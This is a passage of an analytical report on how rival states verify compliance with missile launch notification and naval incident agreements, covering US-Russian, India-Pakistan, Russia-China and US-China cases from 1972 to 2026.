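Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, but the 1988 agreement does not depend on that treaty. That October, the Russian Foreign Ministry said Moscow was still notifying Washington of ballistic missile launches, in a statement that Alberque and colleagues cite. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) says that in 2024 the United States kept sending Russia notices of missile launches and bomber exercises, while withholding New START notifications as a countermeasure. It says both notice agreements are in force independently of New START.

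Commentators sometimes miss that distinction. In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko credited the launch notices to New START on the day the treaty expired.

On 21 November 2024 Russia took the unusual step of notifying the United States before a real strike. It fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, with a non-nuclear warhead at a defence plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon's deputy spokeswoman, Sabrina Singh, said Russia had notified the United States "briefly before the launch, through nuclear risk reduction channels", the Kyiv Independent reported. The Kremlin said the notice came 30 minutes before the launch.

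Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, said that Russia had no duty to announce the launch because the missile was intermediate-range. He attributed the message to an automatic system, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. Two days later he called the warning "simply a responsible move", according to TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. A system that only reacts to launches can't send a warning half an hour before one, so somebody must have decided to enter the launch in it, or at least to let the message be sent.

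It is less clear than Peskov suggested whether the 1988 agreement covered the Oreshnik. The agreement contains no range figure, but the usual dividing line is 5,500 km, which START I used to define an ICBM. Singh described the Oreshnik as a derivative of the RS-26 Rubezh, which Russia had tested slightly beyond that range and treated as an ICBM. But she also called the new missile intermediate-range, so the Pentagon and the Kremlin agreed on its classification. If the Pentagon had classified it as an ICBM instead, the notice would have been about 23 and a half hours late by that classification.

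Alberque and colleagues mention the Oreshnik message alongside the evidence that Russia still complies with the 1988 agreement, but it is better evidence that the channel works and that Moscow sees some value in it. Half an hour's notice is too late to help a ship record the flight, but it could have helped an officer watching a warning screen to identify the missile. Janes reports that Singh attributed early disagreement over the missile's type to the similar flight paths of intermediate-range missiles and ICBMs. Washington did not depend entirely on the notice, because American officials had already warned Ukraine and its allies that Russia might test such a missile, according to the Kyiv Independent.

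### How much does silence prove?

Most information about compliance stays secret. Governments do not publish logs of the notices they send and receive. Alberque and colleagues infer continued compliance largely from the absence of accusations. They also describe implementation since 1988 as solid, with no reported disruptions.

The 2025 compliance report has no chapter on Russia's conduct under the 1988 agreement. It has chapters on Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Vienna Document, so the U.S. State Department was evidently willing to criticise Moscow in public. But the report says that some findings and concerns may appear only in its secret annexes. A missed notice could be among them, especially if proving it meant revealing what a satellite can detect.

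A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how an outsider's confidence depends mostly on the government's willingness to publish what its sensors detect. Suppose an observer starts out believing there is a 20% chance that Russia launched a missile without notice in a given year, and that American sensors would detect 95% of such launches. If the US government would publish 90% of the cases it detected, a year without a published case lowers the observer's estimate to about 3.5%. If it would publish only 40%, the estimate falls only to about 13%, even with the same sensors.

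An explicit confirmation from the receiving government is stronger evidence than silence, because governments have little reason to vouch for a rival's good behaviour. Peskov confirmed receiving notice of an American test in November 2025, and Singh confirmed the Oreshnik message. A government's statements about its own notices are weaker evidence, but a false claim would carry some risk, because the other government knows whether the notices arrived and could contradict it.

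### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply to Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect those limits for as long as the United States did, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The 1988 agreement on launch notices has no end date, so the notices did not depend on a similar promise.

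On 11 August 2026, the United States and 40 other governments issued a *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, calling on every country that launches ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. They asked for the launch window, the launch area, the planned direction and the general class of the missile or rocket, which the 1988 agreement does not require. They complained that recent missile tests in the Pacific had not followed the usual practice. A month earlier, China had launched a missile from a submarine, reportedly with little warning to Washington.

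Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the American appeal for notice of missile launches as legally unfounded and muddled. It added that the appeal was not addressed to Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on 19 November, also records that Russian officials have restated their commitment to launch notices. On the same day, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. An American proposal for launch notices among all five recognised nuclear powers had not won consensus by May.

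Legal protection for the sensors has weakened. New START's pledge not to interfere with the other side's national technical means (NTM) expired with the treaty, and no arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow now forbids interference with the satellites used to check launch notices. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite goes blind, analysts may now suspect that an attack is under way. The 1971 duty to report signs of interference with warning systems still applies.

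## What happened when missile notices were missing, late or misread?

In January 1995 a false alarm reached Russia's president even though Russia had an accurate notice and a working radar. Later failures, including a joint warning centre that never opened and China's late notices in the Pacific, help distinguish what a notice contributes from what the receiver's own sensors contribute.

### A research rocket and a lost message

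On the morning of 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. No agreement obliged Norway to announce the flight, since the 1988 agreement covers only American and Russian missiles. Norway had still notified Russia and other countries in December, giving a launch window of three weeks or more. On the usual account, the message reached the Russian foreign ministry but never got to the officers who watched the warning radars.

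A radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula, detected the rocket as it climbed. The station is roughly 700 km from Andøya, so the Earth's curvature hid at least the first 40 km of the ascent. The crew saw a fast object rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines could patrol, and dropping stages much as a Trident missile would. Opening an attack with a single missile made some military sense, because a warhead exploding high above Russia could blind the radars before a larger strike.

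The alarm went up the chain of command and activated the electronic briefcase that connects the Russian president to the nuclear command system. Within minutes, radar showed the rocket heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

The radar both raised the alarm and ended it. The notice was still in a ministry, so the officer at the screen had to treat the launch as unexplained. If it had reached him, it would probably have kept the alarm at a low level, but it was weaker evidence than a notice under the 1988 agreement because it gave a three-week launch window rather than a four-day one. An unrelated launch is more likely to fall by chance within three weeks (about 6% of a year) than within four days (about 1%).

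Writers disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote with two colleagues in 1997 that the Russians resolved the alarm only a few minutes before their deadline for deciding how to respond. Sceptics, including the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, answered that the warning system had worked as designed and that activating a briefcase falls far short of ordering a launch. Russia has not published the records that could settle this, and Yeltsin had political reasons to appear in control. Alberque and colleagues simply list the incident among several crises they trace to the collapse of Russia's armed forces after the Cold War.

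### Why Russia's view got worse

A radar alarm is easier to dismiss when satellites show no other launches. Geoffrey Forden, an American physicist who studied the Russian warning system, argued in 2001 that the Oko satellites had probably helped Russia dismiss the 1995 radar alarm by showing no launches from the American missile fields.

Over the next few years that reassurance became less reliable. Each Oko satellite had a usable view of the American missile fields for about six hours a day, so Russia needed at least four working satellites for unbroken coverage. The satellites wore out quickly, and money for replacements was short. By 1999 outside experts estimated that Russia could not watch the fields for several hours a day. The warning radar at Skrunda, in newly independent Latvia, had also shut down in August 1998, leaving a gap in Russia's radar coverage to the northwest.

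More launch notices could not fill such gaps. A notice explains a launch that the receiver has seen, but it does not show that there have been no others. A Russian officer with an alarm from one radar and no satellite overhead would have needed that assurance. The obvious remedy was to share American satellite data with him.

### The joint centre that never opened

In September 1998 Bill Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange information from their warning systems to reduce the danger of a launch "on the basis of false warning" of attack. Over the New Year of 2000, when many people feared that computers would fail at the change of date, American and Russian officers watched the same warning data together at a temporary centre in Colorado. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a memorandum to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, the Joint Data Exchange Center.

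According to Alberque and colleagues, 16 Americans and 19 Russians would staff the centre around the clock, with another 62 Russians in support. The centre was to open a year after the memorandum took effect and run for ten years, with five-year extensions. For each missile, the report would include the time and area of launch and of impact, the general class of missile, and its direction.

The exchange would grow in three phases:

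- At first, each side would report launches of American and Russian ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles that its own warning system had detected.
- The next phase extended this to all detected ballistic missiles with a range above 1,500 km or a peak altitude above 500 km.
- The last phase lowered the range limit to 500 km and added more reports on launches by other countries.

A second memorandum, signed in December 2000, extended launch notices beyond the 1988 agreement to cover shorter-range missiles and all space launches, including those that either country carried out from another state's territory. The sender had to give at least 24 hours' notice of a four-day window, which it could extend with an hour's warning, and had to confirm each launch within 48 hours. The receiver would have learned from these confirmations whether an announced test had gone ahead. The 1988 agreement does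 not provide this information.

Even if the centre had opened, Russian officers there would have been relying on American sensors. Washington had little reason to mislead them about launches by third countries, and an American colleague could have quickly identified something like the Norwegian rocket. But Washington would have had every reason to mislead them about an American attack. Russian officers could have built up some confidence in the American data by comparing it with their own whenever their satellites had a view of the missile fields. However, satellite orbits are predictable, so American planners knew which hours Russia could not check. Another country's sensors reduce honest mistakes about launches, but they cannot replace a state's own national technical means (NTM) if that country plans to deceive.

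Neither memorandum went into operation. Talks on carrying them out stalled in 2001, when George W. Bush took office and put missile defence ahead of joint risk reduction. Plans to put American staff and equipment in the Moscow centre also led to arguments over funding, liability and tax. Russia then refused to apply the launch memorandum while the United States and NATO went ahead with missile defences in Europe. Negotiators tried again under Barack Obama but made little progress, and the two governments gave up after Russia violated the INF Treaty.

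It is hard to say which obstacle mattered most. Practical disputes can last for years when no senior official wants to settle them, and missile defence gave both governments a reason not to. The need was still there in April 2008, when Bush told Putin he was worried that a test launch could cause a misunderstanding and lead to nuclear war, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence that the two men agreed on anything. The 1988 agreement kept working throughout. It needed no shared building or new money, and each side could check much of it alone.

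### The Hague Code and its missing senders

Three other arrangements spread launch notices beyond Washington and Moscow. They differ in how binding they are and in what the sender may leave out.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Lead time and window | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 Hague Code | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | No minimum lead time in the notice clause | Voluntary; cruise missiles left out |
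| 2005 India–Pakistan | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | 72 hours before a five-day window | Cruise missiles; launches from submerged submarines |
| 2009 Russia–China | Ballistic missiles over 2,000 km in listed directions; space rockets | 24 hours; notice valid for 14 days | Other directions; two launches a year that either side may leave unannounced |

More than 140 states now subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation, which is a political commitment. They promise to announce launches in advance, giving the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also promise to report once a year on their launches and missile policies. The notices stay confidential among subscribers.

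Russia's rival proposal of 1999, the Global Control System, would have gone further. It included an international centre that would detect launches and pass the data to every member, so that states without warning satellites could check notices too. It also offered members security guarantees, and Moscow presented it as an alternative to American missile defence. Alberque and colleagues think it failed because of its complexity and the dispute over missile defence. Without such a centre, most subscribers to the Code have no independent way to check the notices they receive.

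The Code's early trouble came from missing notices, and nobody needed a sensor to find the cause. The United States delayed its notices because it wanted to finish the two memoranda with Russia first. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not doing the same. In May 2010 the United States told the other members that it would start. The Moscow Times reported that, in a confidential note obtained by the Associated Press, the United States promised notice of commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of its ICBM and submarine missile launches. The note did not make clear which launches were left out.

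That wording made the American notices less useful as warning. When a country promises to announce only most of its launches, an unannounced launch doesn't breach the promise and signals little. The United States and Russia were still exchanging notices under the 1988 agreement, so the loss mainly affected other countries. Alberque and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to judge from public sources whether either country now follows the Code fully.

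### India, Pakistan and the missile that nobody meant to fire

India and Pakistan agreed in February 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons, to try launch notices, and they signed an agreement in October 2005. Each side must announce a test at least 72 hours before the launch window opens. Launch sites must be more than 40 km from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, the missile's path must stay at least 40 km from both, and its landing point must be at least 75 km away. None of the American-Russian notice agreements put physical limits like these on tests, and ordinary radar near the border can help to check them. The limits matter because neither country had missile-warning satellites in 2005, and a missile fired across the border could arrive within minutes.

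The agreement does not cover cruise missiles, anti-aircraft missiles or anti-satellite weapons, and it covers a submarine missile only if it is tested on land or from a surfaced submarine. It also permits several launches in one window, so an attack could be disguised as a series of tests.

Alberque and colleagues interviewed senior officials in New Delhi and Islamabad between 2022 and 2025, and report that each side has complained that the other failed to announce tests. Some of the complaints concern submarine missiles, so the agreement may not have covered a few of the tests. Interviews with officials from two rival governments are also weak evidence of who broke the rules. But the two governments have kept the agreement in force and, separately, have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through several crises.

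On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile. The missile, which carried no warhead, crossed more than 100 km of Pakistani airspace and crashed. Pakistan's military said the next day that its air defence radars had begun tracking the missile while it was still over India. India did not warn Pakistan by hotline, and acknowledged the accident only about two days after it happened.

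The 2005 agreement did not apply because a BrahMos is a cruise missile. Extending it to cruise missiles would not have helped, since it requires 72 hours' notice, which is impossible for an accidental launch. Pakistan needed an immediate message of the kind that the 1971 Accidents Measures agreement requires between Washington and Moscow. India and Pakistan have had an agreement on accidents since 2007, but it concerns nuclear weapons.

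Pakistan's radars did well, but they could not show whether an Indian officer had made a mistake or India's government had wanted to test Pakistan's defences. Some Pakistani leaders still believe that India fired the missile deliberately, according to Alberque and colleagues. A prompt call might not have persuaded them, but two days of silence made India's explanation harder to accept.

### Russia and China: notices with permitted omissions

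Most Chinese ICBM tests fly north or northeast, towards Russia, so Moscow wanted an agreement with Beijing. The two governments signed one in October 2009 and later extended it to December 2030. It covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 km. China must announce those it fires west, northwest, north or northeast, and Russia must announce those it fires east, northeast, south or southeast. Like the unused American-Russian memorandum of 2000, the agreement requires a second message within 48 hours after the launch.

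In its first five years, the agreement let each side skip the advance notice for one launch. Since then, each may skip it for two launches a year. The allowance protects tests that a government especially wants to hide, but it means a missing notice doesn't by itself prove a violation. If Russian satellites see an unannounced Chinese missile in March and another in June, Moscow can't call either one a violation. Only a third that year would prove one. A Russian duty officer has a harder problem, because the rule doesn't help distinguish a permitted secret test from something worse while the missile is on the screen.

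Good sensors make this bargain tolerable, because Russia can track a northbound Chinese missile itself. The political relationship also helps, since by 2009 the two countries had settled most of their border disputes and promised not to aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. The limits on direction look more dated, because in 2021 China tested a system that can send a weapon part of the way around the Earth in orbit. Alberque and colleagues point out that such a weapon could reach Russia even if China launched it in the opposite direction.

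### China's two Pacific tests

China has no comparable agreement with the United States. On 25 September 2024 it fired an ICBM into the open Pacific for the first time since 1980. The missile flew more than 11,000 km, and China reportedly gave notice to the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. As in 1995, the notice reached a capital but did not reach people who needed it. The missile fell near French Polynesia, which complained that nobody had told it, although Paris had received the notice.

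The next notice came later and caused more trouble. At 12:01 pm Beijing time on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reported that Beijing had notified Australia, New Zealand and Japan beforehand. Papua New Guinea's foreign minister told AFP that the Chinese ambassador had phoned him (Geo News, *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean*, 2026).

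The State Department said that China's notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details, according to *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch* (Frontado, 2026). A month later in Geneva, an American official said that China had not notified some of the countries concerned and had given the others two hours' warning at most (China Military, *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*, 2026). China replied that it had informed the United States and others in advance. Both statements can be true, because the dispute was over how much warning is enough.

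Washington's sensors did not depend on the notice. The State Department said it had monitored the test, and a commercial ship-tracking company had spotted two Chinese tracking ships in the Pacific beforehand. Two hours gave an American warning officer enough time to connect the launch with the message, but was too short to send a ship to record the flight, since a ship at 20 knots covers only about 74 km in that time. If China wanted to prevent a false alarm without helping American intelligence, two hours' notice suited both aims.

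Pacific island governments were in a weaker position because they have no warning satellites, and a few hours' notice leaves little time to alert fishing boats and aircraft. Robert Underwood, who directs a think tank on Pacific island security, told Newsweek that the Chinese missile crossed island states, while American tests from California to the Marshall Islands do not, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). These states have to rely mostly on early, detailed notices for the information a great power gets from its sensors.

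In a joint statement on 11 August, the United States and 40 other governments therefore asked for 24 hours' notice and clear warnings to ships and aircraft. They argued that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development" (quoted in Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). RT reported that Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the appeal and accused its sponsors of disrespect towards the Geneva conference.

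### Why China declines a formal agreement

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied the same day, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). He said the Hague Code does not bind China because China does not subscribe to it, and that China's notice in July was a gesture of goodwill. He also said that the United States had not properly met its own responsibilities on test notices, and that China had conducted only three ICBM tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers. Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the joint statement hypocritical the next day.

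Li was right about the Code, whose notice clause also does not mention 24 hours. That figure appears in the 1988 agreement, which China never signed. The American record before 2010 gives some support to his charge of double standards, but his count of three tests is less convincing. It matches the flights into the Pacific in 1980, 2024 and 2026, so it apparently leaves out every ICBM that China has fired over its own territory.

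China's objections predate this dispute. Chinese officials have said that established missile powers wrote the Hague Code to suit themselves and paid too little attention to developing countries that want space rockets. They would rather discuss the subject at the United Nations, where every state has a voice. They have sometimes argued that launch notices should be part of a wider settlement on the imbalance between nuclear arsenals, and that the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals, should cut first. China also presents its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as a risk-reduction measure that others should copy.

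China also objects to notices on grounds of secrecy. Its nuclear force has been much smaller than the American one, and it relies on concealment and mobile launchers to survive an attack. Routine notices could reveal patterns in its testing, so Chinese policymakers say the same rule would hurt China more than the United States. When the United States proposed an agreement on naval incidents like the one it has with Russia, China objected to the comparison because it implied that China and the United States were adversaries.

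Alberque and colleagues, whose study had British government funding, also suspect less principled motives. They think China fears criticism for the number of missiles it tests and worries that the United States would take more risks in East Asia if it felt safer there. These are outsiders' inferences, but China's agreement with Russia weakens the argument that it needs secrecy. In that agreement, China promised to give at least 24 hours' notice and describe impact areas, in exchange for confidentiality, limits on direction and two exempt launches a year. China is evidently willing to give some advance notice when it trusts the recipient more and keeps a way to opt out.

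Military contacts with Washington have since increased. On 26 September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two governments would complete preparations for a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

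## What gave the Incidents at Sea agreement its credibility?

Most of the rules in the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement concern how crews behave when they meet, and only one requires advance notice. A satellite could rarely prove, for example, that one destroyer had cut across another's bow. The agreement therefore fits poorly with the idea that rivals believed each other's notices because of national technical means (NTM).

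### Collisions and close passes

In the 1950s, most dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft flew beside Soviet territory, and sometimes over it, to locate radars. More than a hundred airmen died in that phase, according to McKinney's review *Incidents at Sea* (2019). From about 1960, reconnaissance satellites took over some of this work, and the riskiest flights became less common.

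Encounters at sea got worse as the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet and sent it to follow American aircraft carriers. Soviet crews aimed weapons, fired flares, shone searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close, as the naval historian David Winkler recounts in a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). American jets flew low over Soviet ships, and Moscow repeatedly protested. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, later head of the US Navy, called it a "running game of chicken". He had taken part himself as a destroyer captain in the Baltic in 1962.

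On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer USS Walker collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan, and the next day a second Soviet destroyer hit it. Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, wanted the government to consider letting the navy open fire in such cases. In April 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed talks instead.

Moscow took two and a half years to accept the offer. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated passes near the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. In November 1970 a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier Ark Royal, and Soviet sailors died. The Soviet foreign ministry accepted talks the next day, but Winkler doubts that the collision was the reason, because no government bureaucracy reacts that fast. A Soviet captain gave an American delegate another explanation in 1971: the navy had put officers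 in their early thirties in command of new missile ships and worried that some lacked the maturity and skill to handle them.

### What the agreement required

The American navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet naval commander, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out its rules. Ships operating close together must stay well clear of each other and must not hinder ships launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Ships in sight of one another must use agreed signals, and in 1974 the two navies added their own code for messages missing from the international signal code.

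A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships and other non-military vessels. The agreement covers submarines only when they are on the surface.

The Soviet side had wanted fixed minimum distances. A rule of, say, 500 metres would have been easier to enforce than "well clear", because radar can measure distance, while "well clear" depends on a seaman's judgement. The Americans refused and kept the vaguer rule, partly because fixed distances would have hindered their intelligence collection by stopping their ships from getting close. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) records that both sides agreed to have a committee study the idea, but Washington never changed its position.

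The agreement requires public warnings to mariners and airmen, usually three to five days ahead. A warning need not name the hazard, as the State Department notes, so it is almost impossible to write a false one. A satellite might show that a missile came down inside the area, but the receiver has no description to compare with it. The important breach is a hazard without a warning, and nearby crews are the most likely to notice one.

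### Evidence from the ships themselves

When one ship endangers another, the endangered crew is there to record it. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) tells commanders how to build a case from that record. The instructions come from one navy, long after the Cold War, so they are a better guide to the method than to what crews did in the 1970s.

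| Suspected breach | Evidence the US Navy wants |
|---|---|
| Dangerous manoeuvre | Charts of both ships' movements, with position, course, speed, bearing and range; pictures that show the ship's wake |
| Aiming guns at a ship | Video or a series of photographs showing the weapons move, and the motion of the reporting ship |
| Ignoring or misusing signals | A timed list of signals and replies; pictures of the flags and flashing lights |

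The navy considers clear video by far the most convincing evidence. It wants the footage to include part of the reporting ship in the foreground, for perspective. Close-ups taken for intelligence purposes are "of limited value", because a sharp picture of a Soviet gun mount does not show which ship was steering towards the other.

Incident reports go up the chain of command twice, first as a quick message and then as a detailed file within 15 working days. The message gives officers in Washington enough information to discuss the incident with the Russian naval attaché soon afterwards. In Moscow, the American attaché receives Russian complaints. Under the instructions, these exchanges are not diplomatic protests, which go through diplomatic channels. The detailed files cover alleged American breaches as well as Russian ones and are the basis for the annual review.

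Most of this evidence is not secret. The instructions leave the details of an incident unclassified by default, so an American admiral can show his Russian counterpart the film. Film shot from a ship's deck, unlike evidence from a secret satellite, reveals little that the other crew has not already seen.

### The Harlan County, April 1980

The procedure came under strain in the spring of 1980, a few months after Soviet forces entered Afghanistan. The US Navy sent a landing ship, USS Harlan County, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six breaches by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Navy officials complained to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April.

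The annual review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and on 29 April one of his vice admirals asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against it. He warned that the Soviet Union might claim the United States had broken the agreement, and said the review was the place to seek redress for violations. His view prevailed, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the incidents.

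The Americans turned down the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Winkler does not record whether the Soviets admitted any of the eight alleged breaches. The attaché's complaint evidently did not stop the harassment at once, since two more incidents followed the first six. But the evidence reached people with authority over the Soviet fleet within about a month, while most other contacts were breaking down.

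### Why being caught did not settle the matter

The earlier rule for when a state benefits from hiding an event assumes that the state loses its gain once its rival detects the event. That assumption doesn't hold for harassment. A captain who steers at a carrier to show displeasure wants the carrier's crew to notice, so he keeps his gain even when they film him. If that gain is h and the penalty is c, he benefits from harassment whenever h is greater than c, however good the cameras are. Evidence deters him only if it leads to a penalty, and much of the penalty here came from superiors who wanted the agreement to last.

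The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones explained in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) why both navies might want the agreement to work. Each had valuable ships that a collision could cripple, and each could retaliate in kind. Professional seamen conducted the talks with little publicity, so neither side had to defend a concession in public. Both sides also had witnesses to most incidents, which left them less to argue about. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, likewise credits the naval staffs, who needed only two sessions of nine days to negotiate the agreement.

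Winkler puts more weight on the regular contact and on what it meant to the Soviet Navy. The agreement made the navy the only Soviet service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which brought it prestige in a military dominated by the army. The navy therefore had something to lose if the reviews stopped. Winkler writes that, over the years, its delegates proved willing to admit fault when their ships had broken the rules.

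Personal trust also helped make the agreement credible, though it had an odd start. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way to the first review, in May 1973. The American chairman, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, falsely told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Weinel never understood why he had said this, but Alekseyev took it as candor and told others that Weinel was an honest man.

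Both sides changed their conduct. In 1983 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at a review. After Soviet complaints, the US Navy had also changed how its fighters met Soviet bombers. Each side could describe the conduct it disliked and then watch for it at sea, so a promise to stop was easy to check.

Nearly all of this testimony is American. McKinney criticises Winkler's book for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault. The evidence about Soviet motives is mostly what American delegates guessed or heard.

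### Did incidents become rarer?

American officials thought incidents at sea became less frequent after the agreement. In 1985 Lehman described their frequency as "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes the figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not say who counted the incidents.

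A count of incidents also means little without the number of encounters. A fall from 100 incidents to 40 over those two years would mean a 73% drop in risk per encounter if encounters rose by half, but only a 20% drop if they fell by half. The growth of the Soviet fleet made incidents more likely, but other changes made them less likely: American carriers left the coast of Vietnam in 1973, relations between the two governments improved for a while, and young Soviet captains gained experience.

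The way navies report incidents can distort the figures further. A captain has more reason to record a near miss when an annual meeting will discuss it, which would raise the count after 1972 and hide some of the improvement. But units can also underreport incidents. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) said that Navy units were failing to report incidents with Russian forces, and that this weakened the American position at the annual talks.

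The 1973 Arab-Israeli war offers somewhat better evidence than the totals. When the agreement was only 17 months old, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit, though both governments had strong reasons to restrain their captains in such a serious crisis anyway.

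### When politics got in the way

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner near Sakhalin Island, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then tried to obstruct American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement had set up, and Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Soviets stopped. At the 1984 review, according to an American rear admiral whom Winkler quotes, the Soviets discussed their conduct openly and did everything possible to save the agreement.

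In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships rammed both. Film of the ramming survives, so what happened was never in doubt. The Incidents at Sea agreement could not settle who was right, because it covered only the high seas. At the agreement's review that summer, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments settled the legal question in a separate agreement.

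Video has not stopped Russian pilots from flying close to American ships since then. In April 2016, two Russian attack aircraft made repeated low passes over the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic, and the crew filmed them. The two navies held their annual review in Moscow that June. The following February, another Russian aircraft flew within 200 yards of USS Porter in the Black Sea, at 300 feet and more than 500 knots, according to an article by the historian Moss for the U.S. Naval Institute (2018). Moss thinks the time may have come for fixed distances, which Russian officials still want. Fixed distances would make a breach easier to prove, but they would do little to stop a pilot whose commanders approve of the flight.

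The reviews lasted. The two navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the US Navy was still telling its commanders to collect better evidence for the next review.

### Why there is no Chinese version

Accounts differ on who turned down a similar agreement between the United States and China. China reportedly objected to an American proposal, which implies that Washington made one, but Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* maintains that Washington never offered to discuss the idea. Pedrozo, who took part in maritime talks with China in the 1990s, writes that American policymakers consistently rejected calls for such a pact. He agreed with them, partly because it would have treated China's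 navy as an equal. In 2012 he pointed out that the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none, though China now has three.

His other objections have held up better. China disputes the right of foreign forces to gather intelligence within its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast. Moscow and Washington, by contrast, both wanted wide freedom at sea and could agree on rules for using it. Many of the vessels that harassed American ships also did not belong to China's navy. A navy-to-navy agreement would have covered only one of the five vessels that surrounded the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable in March 2009. The others were two civilian government vessels and two cargo ships that tried to snag the cable Impeccable was towing.

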